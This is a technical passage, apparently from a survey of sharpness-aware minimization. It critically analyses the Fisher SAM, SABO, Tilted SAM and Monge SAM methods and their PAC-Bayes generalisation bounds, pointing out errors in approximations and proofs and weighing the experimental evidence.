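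To derive the approximation, fix an input and write the ratio of the perturbed probability to the original one as 1 + u(y). Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so u averages to zero under the original distribution. The divergence is the average of (1 + u)·log(1 + u). Since log(1 + u) is u − u²/2 up to third-order terms, the product is u + u²/2 up to third order, and its average is half the average of u². To first order u equals εᵀ∇log p, which gives

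KL(p(y|x,w+ε) ‖ p(y|x,w)) ≈ ½ εᵀF ε

after averaging over inputs.

To second order, the KL divergence is ½εᵀFε in both directions. The appendix to *Fisher SAM* gives εᵀFε, without the ½, because it replaces log(1 + u) with u. This drops the term −u²/2, which is of the same order as the u² it keeps. The same approximation explains a footnote in which Kim and colleagues incorrectly state that the divergence in the reverse direction vanishes for small perturbations. Vu (2026) gives the expansion with the correct factor in *Fisher Width*.

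We can check this on a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Shifting the mean by ε gives a KL divergence of exactly ε²/(2s²). The derivative of the log-density with respect to m is (y − m)/s², whose average square is 1/s², so F = 1/s². The divergence is therefore Fε²/2, and Fε² is too large by a factor of two.

The slip is harmless in itself, but the ellipsoid εᵀFε ≤ γ² approximates a KL ball of radius γ/√2, not γ. At γ = 0.1 it allows a divergence of about 0.005 nats, not 0.01.

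A bigger problem is that the approximation is accurate only for small perturbations, while the ellipsoid can contain large ones. Suppose a network with two weights a and b predicts a Gaussian with mean a·b·x, in units where the average of x² divided by the variance is 1. At a = b = 1, all four entries of F equal 1, and the KL divergence of a perturbed network is half the squared change in ab. The network with a = 2 and b = 0 predicts a mean of zero for every input. Its εᵀFε is (1 − 1)² = 0, so it lies in the ellipsoid for every radius γ. Its true divergence is 0.5 nats, so the exact ball at γ = 0.1 excludes it. The network with a = 10 and b = 0.1 makes the same predictions as the original and lies in the exact ball, but its εᵀFε is (9 − 0.9)² = 65.6, so it lies outside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid therefore loses the invariance under rescaling that motivated the ball. It remains invariant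 under linear changes of coordinates, but under other smooth changes only for small perturbations.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem by Kim and colleagues is about the ellipsoid. Under regularity conditions on F, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, all weights w in the parameter space satisfy

E_ε[L_D(w + ε)] ≤ max_{εᵀFε≤γ²} L_S(w + ε) + √( O(k + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1) ),

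where the noise ε comes from N(0, σ²F(w)⁻¹) and σ = γ/(√k + √log(n)). The noise is large in directions that hardly affect the predictions and small in sensitive ones. Because the left side keeps the noise, the theorem does not need SAM's proviso about it.

The proof applies the PAC-Bayes theorem with posterior Q = N(w, σ²F(w)⁻¹). A list of isotropic Gaussian priors was enough for the SAM theorem because the posterior there has the same shape wherever training ends. Here the posterior's shape depends on the trained weights, and a prior with a very different shape would add a large amount to KL(Q‖P) for each weight.

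Kim and colleagues deal with this by covering the parameter space with J ellipsoids before seeing the data. The jth ellipsoid has a fixed centre c_j and contains all w with

(w − c_j)ᵀF(c_j)(w − c_j) ≤ r².

The proof allows a different size for each ellipsoid and later takes the largest. Each ellipsoid gets its own prior P_j = N(c_j, σ²F(c_j)⁻¹) and a failure probability of δ/J. By the union bound, the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all J priors at once with log(n/δ) replaced by log(n/δ) + log J.

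After training, w lies in at least one ellipsoid, and the proof uses that ellipsoid's prior. The divergence is

KL(Q‖P_j) = ½[ tr(F(c_j)F(w)⁻¹) − k + log(det F(w)/det F(c_j)) + (w − c_j)ᵀF(c_j)(w − c_j)/σ² ].

The last term is at most r²/σ² by the choice of ellipsoid. For the others, the regularity conditions require F to be nearly constant across each ellipsoid. Its eigenvalues may vary by a relative amount of at most ε_min, a small constant, and the entries of F(c_j)F(w)⁻¹ may differ from those of the identity matrix by at most ε_min. The trace is then at most k + kε_min and the logarithm at most kε_min, so

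KL(Q‖P_j) ≤ r²/(2σ²) + kε_min.

What remains is to replace the average empirical loss by the maximum, as in the SAM proof. Because the noise is not round, the proof first transforms it to u = F^{1/2}ε, which has the same variance σ² in every direction, and εᵀFε is then simply ‖u‖². This is called whitening. The chi-square bound now applies to u, and with l_max as the upper limit on the loss outside the ellipsoid, the result is

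E_ε[L_D(w + ε)] ≤ max_{εᵀFε≤γ²} L_S(w + ε) + l_max/√n + √( [r²/(2σ²) + kε_min + log(n/δ) + log J] / (2(n − 1)) ).

The number of ellipsoids needed to fill a k-dimensional region grows exponentially with k, so log J is O(k). Since 1/σ² is about k/γ², the first term is also O(k), and the stated theorem follows.

The argument does not use the definition of F. It works for any positive definite matrix that varies smoothly with w and does not depend on the training data, and with the identity matrix it gives a bound for a Euclidean ball. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a Fisher ellipsoid to generalise better than another shape.

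### What O(k) hides

Kim and colleagues describe the complexity term as asymptotically the same as SAM's apart from constants. But SAM's term contains k·log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²), up to a small correction, and this logarithmic part becomes small for weights close to the centre of the prior. The Fisher SAM term is the same for every w in the parameter space and adds a fixed number of nats per weight, like the bounds based on counting weights.

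For the WideResNet with 36.5 million weights and 50,000 training images, taking O(k) as exactly k gives a complexity term of √(36,500,000/49,999), or 27, so the k term alone makes the bound vacuous. The constant hidden in O(k) would have to be below 0.0014 to bring this term below 1.

A simple case shows that the constant is much larger. Suppose F is the same everywhere and the parameter space is itself a Fisher ellipsoid of size R. Each small ellipsoid fills a fraction (r/R)^k of the volume, so a cover needs at least (R/r)^k of them. The terms inside the square root that grow with k then add up to at least about

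k·[ r²/(2γ²) + log(R/r) ].

Shrinking the ellipsoid increases the logarithm, and enlarging it increases the first term. Their sum is smallest at r = γ, so if R is at least γ, the sum is at least k/2, or 18 million nats, and the complexity term is at least 13.5.

If R is smaller than γ, one ellipsoid is enough and the complexity term is 13.5·R/γ, which is below 1 only if R < 0.074γ. Every network that training could produce would then have to lie within a region less than a tenth as wide as the perturbations in the worst-case term, which would leave nothing to learn.

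The condition on ε_min is just as demanding. The complexity term reaches 1 at 100,000 nats, and kε_min alone stays below that only if ε_min < 0.0027. So F can vary by at most about a quarter of a percent within each ellipsoid.

Kim and colleagues suggest choosing r small enough to guarantee this, given how fast F⁻¹ changes with w. Their calculation wrongly assumes that the largest entry of a matrix product is at most the product of the largest entries. For example, if A and B are both 2 × 2 matrices of ones, every entry of AB is 2. For k × k matrices the correct inequality has an extra factor of k, so the ellipsoids may have to be up to k times smaller. That can add k·log k to log J, which is 17.4 nats for each of the 36.5 million weights, and log J would no longer be O(k). Assuming that F is nearly constant on each ellipsoid avoids the mistake, but then r has to be small enough for that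 assumption to hold.

Covering works much better when only a few parameters need it. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) adapts the SAM bound to models with two groups of parameters and perturbs only the second group. The proof covers the space Θ of the first group with N(r,Θ) points, which changes log(n/δ) to log(n·N(r,Θ)/δ). If the first group had five parameters and the cover used 1,000 values for each, this would add about 35 nats.

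### The conditions on F and the loss

The noise distribution N(0, σ²F⁻¹) exists only if F is invertible. Kim and colleagues note that a parametrisation without redundancy ensures this, and that one can "mildly" assume it. But neural networks are redundant. Moving the weights along a ReLU rescaling doesn't change the predictions, so F is zero in that direction. Dinh and colleagues observe that this continuum of equivalent weights makes the metric singular.

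For ten classes, each image contributes a matrix of rank at most nine to F, so averaging over 50,000 training images gives a rank of at most 450,000. In a network with 36.5 million weights, F is then zero in at least 98.8% of directions. The ellipsoid extends to infinity along all of them, as it did in the network with two weights, and the worst-case term may include networks with useless predictions however small γ is.

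The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to F. The theorem's proof still works for the damped matrix. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the damped matrix no longer corresponds to distances between output distributions. The damped ellipsoid includes a Euclidean penalty, so rescaling the network changes the ellipsoid.

A second difficulty is that the priors' shapes depend on F(c_j), which the theorem treats as an average over the true, unknown distribution of inputs. Estimating F from the training images would make the priors depend on the training set, and the PAC-Bayes theorem would no longer apply. F needs no labels, since y comes from the model, so a separate collection of unlabelled images would do. The posterior, and with it the worst-case term, should then use the same estimate. If the posterior instead used the training images and each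 of its noise variances came out 10% larger than the prior's, the mismatch would add 0.0023 nats per weight, or about 85,600 nats for 36.5 million weights. That alone would bring the complexity term to 0.93.

The proof needs the loss to be bounded, but the regularity conditions don't restrict the loss. The constant l_max appears only in the tail term l_max/√n, although it should also multiply the square-root complexity term, as in any PAC-Bayes bound for a loss with range larger than 1. For cross-entropy with all predicted probabilities kept above 0.001, l_max is 6.9, so this correction makes the complexity term almost seven times larger.

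### The algorithm that runs in practice

Like SAM, Fisher SAM replaces the loss near w by a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss. Maximising gᵀε subject to εᵀFε ≤ γ² with a Lagrange multiplier shows that ε must be proportional to F⁻¹g, and the constraint then fixes its length:

ε* = γF⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g).

The rest of each update is the same as in SAM, and with F equal to the identity matrix the two methods coincide.

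Kim and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a Gaussian with unknown mean m and standard deviation s, where F is exactly diagonal with entries 1/s² and 2/s². Within the ellipse, the mean can shift by up to γs, so the search is wide where s is large. They constructed a loss with a flat minimum near s = 30 and a slightly lower but sharper one near s = 13. From a starting point with a large s, Fisher SAM reached the flat minimum and SAM reached the sharp one.

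In a network, F has k² entries, so the algorithm needs a substitute that takes less compute. Kim and colleagues first keep only the diagonal and use the observed labels, so they average the squared gradients of the individual training examples in a batch. They then square the average gradient instead, because automatic differentiation software computes that average anyway. The ith diagonal entry becomes g_i², where g is the batch gradient. The running time is then almost identical to SAM's, at 0.2334 seconds per batch against 0.2322.

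The second replacement can be very inaccurate near a minimum. For example, when we fit the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation s to data, the average gradient at the best fit is zero, so its square is also zero, but the true Fisher information is 1/s². To justify the replacement, Kim and colleagues cite an identity that relates the two quantities for batches of M examples out of n. When the gradient over the full training set is zero, the identity implies that the average squared gradient is M(n − 1)/(n − M) times the expected square of the batch gradient. With batches of 128 from 50,000 images, this factor is 128.3, so the squared batch gradient is on average about 128 times too small.

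In their experiments, Kim and colleagues made a further change that makes the substitute matter even less. They used 1/(1 + ηg_i²) as the ith diagonal entry of the inverse, usually with η = 1. If the gradient has length 1 and its squared length is spread evenly over 36.5 million weights, each g_i² is about 0.00000003 and the inverse is practically the identity. Even if the spread is uneven, at most ten weights can have g_i² of 0.1 or more. At that gradient length, Fisher SAM takes nearly the same step as SAM with radius γ. Gradients can be longer than 1 early in training, and then the correction has more effect.

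The theorem does not cover this algorithm, because the diagonal matrix changes from batch to batch and depends on the training labels, so no prior fixed in advance can match it. The matrix is also a poor measure of the KL divergence between predictions. The improvements in test accuracy that Kim and colleagues report are therefore evidence about a modified SAM step and provide little evidence about KL balls.

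### Other ways to get an invariant measure

Kristiadi and colleagues show that any positive definite matrix, not only the Fisher matrix, gives invariance under a change of coordinates, provided one transforms the matrix along with the weights. If w = φ(v) and J is the matrix of derivatives of φ, the Euclidean ball ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ becomes, for small perturbations, the ellipsoid ε′ᵀJᵀJε′ ≤ ρ² in the new coordinates, which contains the same networks. The practical advantage of the exact Fisher matrix is that recomputing it in the new coordinates gives the transformed matrix. However, transforming a Euclidean ball this way does not answer the ReLU argument by Dinh and colleagues, because their rescaling moves between two points in the same coordinates.

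Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Monge SAM*, criticise Fisher SAM's diagonal approximation for ignoring correlations between weights. They instead use the matrix I + ggᵀ, which measures distance along the surface of the loss function and has a simple inverse. The resulting perturbation is SAM's divided by √(1 + ‖g‖²), so a gradient of length 10 shrinks it by a factor of about 10. When they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images to text, Monge SAM reached a loss of 0.584 at all three learning rates tested, while SAM diverged to 4.852 at two of them.

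Jacobsen and Arvanitidis call the method invariant under reparametrisation, but this holds only if one also transforms the identity matrix, as Kristiadi and colleagues recommend. Recomputing the formula in new coordinates gives a different result. For example, if the loss has slope 1 in a single weight w, the perturbation is ρ/√2 and the loss rises by 0.71ρ. If the parameter is v = w/10 instead, the slope is 10, the perturbation of v is ρ/√101, and the loss rises by 0.995ρ. Ordinary SAM would give rises of ρ and 10ρ, so the new matrix makes the result much less dependent on coordinates.

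*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian. At a minimum, F and H transform in the same way under a change of coordinates, so the trace stays the same. But if the model's probabilities are correct, the Hessian of the expected cross-entropy equals F, so the trace is k at every such minimum.

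Ahmed and colleagues also state a PAC-Bayes bound on the generalisation gap, with this sharpness in a denominator. A sharper minimum therefore gets a smaller bound, although they claim the opposite. The denominator also contains the smallest eigenvalue of F, so the bound is infinite when redundancy in the network makes that eigenvalue zero. The noise in the bound is the same in all directions, so the predictor it describes does not follow the Fisher geometry.

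Ahmed and colleagues' experiments do not separate Fisher sharpness from the ordinary trace of the Hessian either. On handwritten digits, the ratio of Fisher sharpness to the trace was about 499 at batch sizes of both 128 and 512. They acknowledge that their diagonal estimate of F is only approximately invariant to rescaling a network's layers.

Vu's *Fisher Width* measures the size of a set of models instead of using a worst-case loss. The Fisher width of a set T is the average, over standard Gaussian vectors z, of the largest value of zᵀF^{1/2}v for v in T. It does not change when T and F are transformed together. For a class of models whose losses change smoothly relative to the Fisher metric, Vu bounds the generalisation gap by a multiple of the width of T − T, the set of all differences between members of T, divided by √n. If T is a Fisher ellipsoid of radius γ, the width of T − T is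 about 2γ√k. With γ = 0.1, k = 36.5 million weights and n = 50,000 examples, the width divided by √n is 5.4 before any constants. Unlike the complexity term in Fisher SAM, this quantity shrinks in proportion to γ, but it falls below 1 only when γ is below about 0.019. Vu's analysis also assumes that F is positive definite, which excludes networks with redundant parameters.

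## A KL ball of weight distributions

The worst-case terms in the SAM and Fisher SAM theorems come from a search for one high-loss weight vector near the trained one. PAC-Bayes bounds are about distributions over weights, so the search can also range over distributions. The KL ball of radius r nats around the posterior Q contains every distribution Q′ with KL(Q′‖Q) ≤ r, and the worst-case term is the largest expected loss E_Q′[L_S] over this ball. If Q is Gaussian, a distribution concentrated on a single weight vector has infinite KL divergence from Q, so the ball excludes it. High-loss weights that are very rare under the noise therefore affect the worst-case term much less than they do with a Euclidean ball.

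### Training without gradients

Ye, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Black-Box Optimization*, use such a ball to train models whose gradients are unavailable. Someone who rents access to a language model, for instance, can try out a prompt and measure the loss but cannot differentiate through the model. Their method, SABO, keeps a Gaussian Q = N(w, Σ) over the parameters, with a diagonal covariance matrix Σ, and looks for the w and Σ that minimise

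max_{KL(Q′‖Q)≤r} E_Q′[L_S],

where Q′ is also a Gaussian with diagonal covariance. Ye and colleagues write the budget as ρ², so r = ρ².

Averaging the loss over a Gaussian means we don't need gradients of the model. The gradient of E_Q[L_S] with respect to w is E_Q[Σ⁻¹(v − w)L_S(v)], which we can estimate from loss values at sampled points v. A similar formula gives the gradient with respect to Σ. We call these two gradients g and G.

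To find the worst Gaussian in the ball, SABO replaces the expected loss by its linear approximation and adds the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivatives to zero shifts the mean by Σg/λ and changes the covariance to (Σ⁻¹ − 2G/λ)⁻¹. The mean thus moves towards higher loss, and the noise grows in directions where more noise raises the loss. To second order, the shift uses ½gᵀΣg/λ² nats of the budget and the new covariance uses ‖ΣG‖²/λ², where ‖ΣG‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Hence

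λ = √( (‖ΣG‖² + ½gᵀΣg) / r ).

This closed form is reliable only for small budgets. When r exceeds ¼, an entry of 2ΣG/λ can exceed 1, which makes the formula's variance negative.

The rest of each step follows SAM. SABO estimates g and G from N parameter vectors drawn from Q. It then draws N more from the perturbed Gaussian to estimate the gradients at that distribution, g′ and G′, and uses these to update the original Q. With learning rate β, the new mean is w − βΣg′ and the new inverse covariance is Σ⁻¹ + 2βG′.

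### A theorem without a prior

Ye and colleagues also state a generalisation bound for a loss that is convex in the parameters. For n training examples (their M) and confidence parameter δ (their κ), it says that for any w, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_D(w) ≤ max_{KL(Q′‖Q)≤r} E_Q′[L_S] + √( (r + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The budget r stands where a PAC-Bayes bound would have KL(Q‖P), and the statement mentions no prior.

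The inequality is false for trained weights, and the earlier example of memorised coin-flip labels also works with a convex loss. In a linear regression with at least as many weights as examples and linearly independent inputs, some w fits all the ±1 labels exactly. If the noise scale is tiny and there are many examples, the right side is close to zero for this w, but the expected squared error on new coin flips is at least 1.

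The mistake is in the choice of prior. The proof applies the PAC-Bayes theorem to Q and then picks P from the distributions for which KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) is at most r. This makes KL(Q‖P) at most r, which is how r enters the complexity term. But Q is centred on the trained weights, so a prior chosen to be near Q depends on the training data. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing their set of priors before seeing the data. The problem also does not arise if w and Σ are fixed before the data arrive, but then Hoeffding's inequality gives a better bound without PAC-Bayes.

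The proof also assumes that the loss is both convex in the weights and between 0 and 1, but a convex function on the whole weight space that is bounded above must be constant. Convexity is used only in the last step, to replace the average loss E_Q[L_D] by the loss L_D(w) at the mean. Without that step, the result is about the Gaussian-perturbed predictor, and the loss only has to be bounded.

There are two ways to repair the prior. The first keeps r in the complexity term and fixes P before training. The bound then holds for the perturbed predictor, but only for posteriors Q close enough to P that KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≤ r. Even for these posteriors, the bound is too loose to be useful. Since KL(P‖Q) ≤ r, P lies in the ball around Q, so the worst-case term is at least E_P[L_S], the expected loss of a predictor that has learned nothing from the data. For a ten-class problem and a prior around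 a random initialisation, that is an error rate of about 90%.

The other repair puts the true divergence back. For any prior P fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q and every budget r ≥ 0 satisfy

E_Q[L_D] ≤ max_{KL(Q′‖Q)≤r} E_Q′[L_S] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

This follows from the PAC-Bayes theorem because Q belongs to its own ball, so the maximum is at least the average under Q. We can choose r after seeing the data because it does not appear in the complexity term. The best choice is r = 0, which removes the worst-case term.

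### How far a budget reaches

Suppose Q and Q′ have the same covariance σ²I. The divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so a budget of r nats lets the mean move by at most

σ√(2r).

A KL ball of radius r lets the mean of the Gaussian move by at most σ√(2r), which is 0.45σ for r = 0.1. The noise has a typical length of σ√k for k weights, or 1,000σ for a million weights. The mean can move that far only if r is at least k/2, or half a nat per weight. In the network with 36.5 million weights, moving the whole Gaussian as far as the radius in the SAM theorem would require a KL radius of about 18.3 million nats.

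A KL radius of 0.1 nats allows little change in the noise scale either. Multiplying the standard deviations of all k weights by 1 + a gives a KL divergence of about ka² nats, so with a million weights they can all grow together by only 0.03%. The ball does allow a large change in a few weights. If only one weight's distribution changes, its variance can rise by 77%.

With a fixed covariance σ²I, SABO's objective is exactly the SAM objective with radius σ√(2r), applied to the smoothed loss E_ε[L_S(w + ε)] instead of L_S(w). The smoothing averages over perturbations of length σ√k, and the maximum adds a much shorter shift.

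The experiments used far larger budgets. Ye and colleagues tuned prompts for RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on six text classification tasks, with 200, 500 or 1,000 parameters. They tried √r between 10 and 500, which gives budgets between 100 and 250,000 nats. With 200 parameters, even 100 nats lets the mean move by 14σ, about the typical length of the noise vector. They also trained a linear classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with some training labels replaced by wrong ones, and tried budgets between 10,000 and 25 million nats.

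The table gives test accuracies in per cent for some of these experiments. INGO, the closest comparison, updates a Gaussian in much the same way but without the worst-case step.

| Task | SABO | INGO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment), 200 parameters | 87.88 | 83.57 | 85.74 |
| RTE (textual inference), 200 parameters | 53.67 | 53.07 | 53.07 |
| SNLI (textual inference), 200 parameters | 40.72 | 38.86 | 40.39 |
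| Fashion-MNIST, correct labels, 100 parameters | 78.10 | 76.68 | 76.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80% label noise, 100 parameters | 66.45 | 46.75 | 65.92 |

SABO did best in all of these comparisons, but several margins are small and the set-up favoured it in two ways. For the prompt tasks, Ye and colleagues gave every method 100 iterations with 100 samples, but SABO evaluates the loss on two sets of samples per iteration, while methods of this type normally use one. They also searched 16 combinations of settings for SABO and four for INGO.

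These results are weak evidence about KL balls. The convergence theorems for SABO require r < k/4, which is 50 nats for 200 parameters and 250 for 1,000. No Fashion-MNIST budget satisfies this, and the smallest prompt budget is the only one that does, and only for 500 or 1,000 parameters. The second-order formula for λ also fails at budgets that are too large, so the perturbed Gaussian need not be close to the worst one in the ball. The accuracies could also result from the search reaching a lower training loss, in which case they would not be evidence about the generalisation gap.

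### The worst distribution of any shape

Nothing in the definition of the ball requires Q′ to be Gaussian. Without that restriction the maximum is easier to compute, because it reduces to a problem in one variable:

sup_{KL(Q′‖Q)≤r} E_Q′[L] = inf_{λ>0} { λr + λ·log E_Q[exp(L/λ)] },

where L(v) is the empirical loss at weights v. One half of this dual formula follows from the change-of-measure inequality used to prove the PAC-Bayes theorem. Applied to the function L/λ, it gives

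E_Q′[L]/λ ≤ KL(Q′‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(L/λ)].

Multiplying by λ and using KL(Q′‖Q) ≤ r shows that the right side of the dual formula is an upper limit for every λ.

The inequality is an equality for one Q′, the exponentially tilted distribution Q_λ, whose density is proportional to q(v)·exp(L(v)/λ). Tilting makes weights with a high loss more likely, and the effect is stronger when λ is small. As λ decreases from infinity, KL(Q_λ‖Q) rises from zero. At the λ where it equals r, Q_λ attains the limit, so it has the highest expected loss of any distribution in the ball. If Q gives positive probability p to the weights with the highest loss, restricting Q to those weights gives a distribution whose KL divergence from Q is log(1/p) nats. When r is larger than that, the worst-case expected loss equals the highest loss.

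Lam's *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) derives the tilted solution for small budgets to find how far a simulation result can be off when its probability model is slightly wrong. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses the counterpart of the dual formula for the lowest expectation in a KL ball.

If the loss is linear in the weights and Q is Gaussian, the worst distribution is also Gaussian. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that it has the same covariance as Q and a shifted mean, and that the worst expected loss is the mean loss under Q plus √(2r) times the loss's standard deviation. They credit this result to Hu and Hong. So for a linear loss, SABO's restriction to Gaussians does not change the worst expected loss.

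### Small budgets

For other losses, the same expression holds approximately when r is small. Let β = 1/λ and ψ(β) = log E_Q[exp(βL)]. Differentiating shows that the tilted distribution has expected loss ψ′(β) and that its divergence from Q is βψ′(β) − ψ(β). If the loss has mean m and variance V under Q, then ψ(β) ≈ mβ + ½Vβ² for small β, so the divergence is about ½Vβ². Setting this equal to r gives β = √(2r/V), and the worst expected loss is

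m + Vβ = m + √(2rV).

Lam proves this expansion and adds the next term, r/(3V) times the third central moment E_Q[(L − m)³]. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds the same square-root growth in the budget for every smooth divergence in the family that includes KL.

*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) builds a reinforcement learning algorithm on the first two terms of the expansion instead of the exact worst case. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the expansion to a ball around a Bayesian posterior and notes that the correction is small if the expected cost is flat where the posterior has its mass, even if the parameters are very uncertain. The same is true of a noisy network, whose sharpness for a small KL ball is the standard deviation of the empirical loss under the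 noise.

Suppose a randomised predictor has an expected loss of 0.05 and the KL budget is 0.1. The worst-case expected loss depends on how the loss varies between draws of the noise. It is largest when 5% of the draws get every training example wrong and the others get every example right. It then equals the largest p with kl(p‖0.05) ≤ 0.1, where kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which gives p ≈ 0.173. No predictor with an expected loss of 0.05 can do worse if the loss lies between 0 and 1, because exp(βL) ≤ 1 − L + L·exp(β) on that range, with equality when L is 0 or 1. The unknown p is the first argument of kl here but the second in Maurer's PAC-Bayes bound, where solving kl(0.05‖p) = 0.1 would give 0.206.

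Real networks are much less extreme, since the empirical loss averages over thousands of examples and should differ little between draws. The last column of the table assumes that the loss is normally distributed with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.005.

| Budget r | All-or-nothing draws, exact | All-or-nothing draws, m + √(2rV) | Standard deviation 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.0507 |
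| 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.147 | 0.0522 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.358 | 0.0571 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.584 | 0.0622 |

For all-or-nothing draws, Lam's third term raises the approximation at r = 0.1 from 0.147 to 0.177, much closer to the exact 0.173. At 3 nats the approximation fails completely, because putting all the weight on the bad draws requires a KL divergence of only log(1/0.05), just under 3.

Near a minimum, the worst case over a small KL ball is close to the average. If H is the Hessian of the loss and the noise is N(0, σ²I), the rise in loss has mean ½σ²·tr(H) and standard deviation σ²√(tr(H²)/2). The worst case over a KL ball of radius r exceeds the average by σ²√(r·tr(H²)). In the earlier illustration with 1,000 equally curved directions, this excess is 2% of the average rise when r = 0.1, whereas the loss at the worst point in the Euclidean ball rises by 36,500 times the average.

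We can certify the worst case over a KL ball, unlike the maximum over a Euclidean ball, because every λ in the dual formula gives a valid upper limit and E_Q[exp(L/λ)] is an ordinary average over noise draws. In the all-or-nothing example, the best λ is about 0.72. If we fix λ at this value beforehand and test 10,000 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.03 to the limit at 99% confidence.

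### Tilted SAM

Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2025), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, turn the logarithm in the dual formula into a training objective,

T_t(w) = (1/t)·log E_ε[exp(t·L_S(w + ε))],

where t ≥ 0 controls the tilt. As t goes to zero, T_t becomes the average loss under the noise. As t goes to infinity with noise uniform on a Euclidean ball, it becomes SAM's maximum. Li and colleagues show that the objective becomes less smooth, and therefore harder to optimise, as t grows.

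With t = 1/λ, T_t(w) is the dual formula without the term λr. By the change-of-measure inequality, it is the largest value of E_Q′[L_S] − KL(Q′‖Q)/t over all distributions Q′. Tilted SAM therefore penalizes KL divergence with weight 1/t instead of limiting it to a fixed radius. For small t, the objective is approximately the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance V, whereas the worst case over a KL ball adds a multiple of the standard deviation. The radius corresponding to a given t is about t²V/2, so it changes with V during training. With t = 20 and a standard deviation of 0.005, it is only 0.005 nats.

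Estimating the gradient of T_t requires samples from the tilted distribution. Li and colleagues start from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to find likely regions, but running it properly would be too slow for a network. Their algorithm instead adds a small random perturbation to the weights, takes one gradient ascent step of length ρ, and repeats this from three to five random starts. It then averages the gradients at the resulting points, giving more weight to points with higher loss. They acknowledge that these samples need not give a consistent estimate of the tilted objective.

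Li and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 71.39% with ordinary training, 76.52% with SAM and 77.78% with Tilted SAM. But Tilted SAM uses more gradient evaluations than SAM, and two versions of SAM given the same amount of computation as Tilted SAM reached 77.40% and 77.52%. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 342 with ordinary training, 233 with SAM and 141 with Tilted SAM. So Tilted SAM found clearly flatter solutions, but it was only about 0.3 points more accurate than SAM with the same amount of computation.

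They also state a generalisation bound. For a loss between 0 and M, any w and any t, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_D(w) − T_t(w) ≤ M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) − Var_ε[exp(t·L_S(w + ε))]/(2t·exp(2tM)) + L_S(w) − E_ε[L_S(w + ε)].

This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality for a single w and a sharpened form of Jensen's inequality. It holds for weights fixed before seeing the data, but it has no complexity term, and the coin-flip example shows that it can fail for trained weights. The tilt also doesn't improve on Hoeffding's inequality. By the sharpened Jensen inequality, T_t(w) minus the variance term is at least E_ε[L_S(w + ε)], so the resulting upper bound on L_D(w) is never below L_S(w) + M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), which Hoeffding's inequality gives directly. Li and colleagues argue that some intermediate t makes their bound tightest, but they bound the difference between the population loss and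 an objective that grows with t.

T_t(w) is at least the average loss under the noise, so replacing E_Q[L_S] with T_t(w) in the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a correct bound for trained weights, for all t at once. As with the KL ball, this replacement only loosens the bound.

### SAM as a relaxation of Bayesian training

Bayesian training also minimises an average loss plus a divergence, E_Q[ℓ] + KL(Q‖P), where ℓ is the training loss. If Q = N(w, σ²I) with σ fixed and the prior P is a Gaussian centred on zero, this means minimising the average of ℓ(w + ε) over ε ~ N(0, σ²I), plus a penalty proportional to ‖w‖². SAM with weight decay replaces the average with a maximum. *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2022) shows how the maximum can arise from the average.

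They describe each Gaussian by the mean of v and the mean of ‖v‖². They regard the expected negative loss as a function of these two quantities and replace it by the largest convex function that lies below it, called the Fenchel biconjugate. Computing this function involves maximising, over all such Gaussians, the average of ℓ(v) − ‖v − m‖²/(2σ²) for a given centre m. An average cannot exceed the maximum, and a Gaussian that shrinks to the best point comes arbitrarily close to it. The result is therefore

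max_ε [ ℓ(m + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²) ],

which is a SAM loss with a penalty on the perturbation where SAM has a hard limit. The penalty equals the KL divergence between N(m + ε, σ²I) and N(m, σ²I), so a perturbation pays for its length in nats. Möllenhoff and Khan prove that for every SAM radius and weight decay there are values of σ and the weight penalty for which the relaxed objective has the same minimisers. The proof assumes that SAM's worst perturbation lies on the surface of the ball.

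Since the biconjugate lies below the expected negative loss, the relaxation gives an upper bound on the expected loss. For a quadratic loss ½vᵀHv, a Gaussian centred on the minimum has expected loss ½σ²·tr(H). Two very narrow Gaussians on opposite sides of the minimum, along its steepest direction, can together have the same mean and the same mean squared length. Because the biconjugate is convex, its value also depends on this mixture, and the relaxed loss is ½kσ² times the largest eigenvalue of H. This equals the largest rise in loss within a Euclidean ball of radius σ√k. The relaxation is therefore as loose as the step from average to maximum in the SAM theorem.

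On a logistic regression with two parameters, Möllenhoff and Khan found almost the same posterior with and without the relaxation. This test favours the relaxation because they used Gaussians with a full covariance matrix, for which there is no gap when the loss is quadratic. The result is therefore little indication of the gap in a large network with independent noise on each weight.

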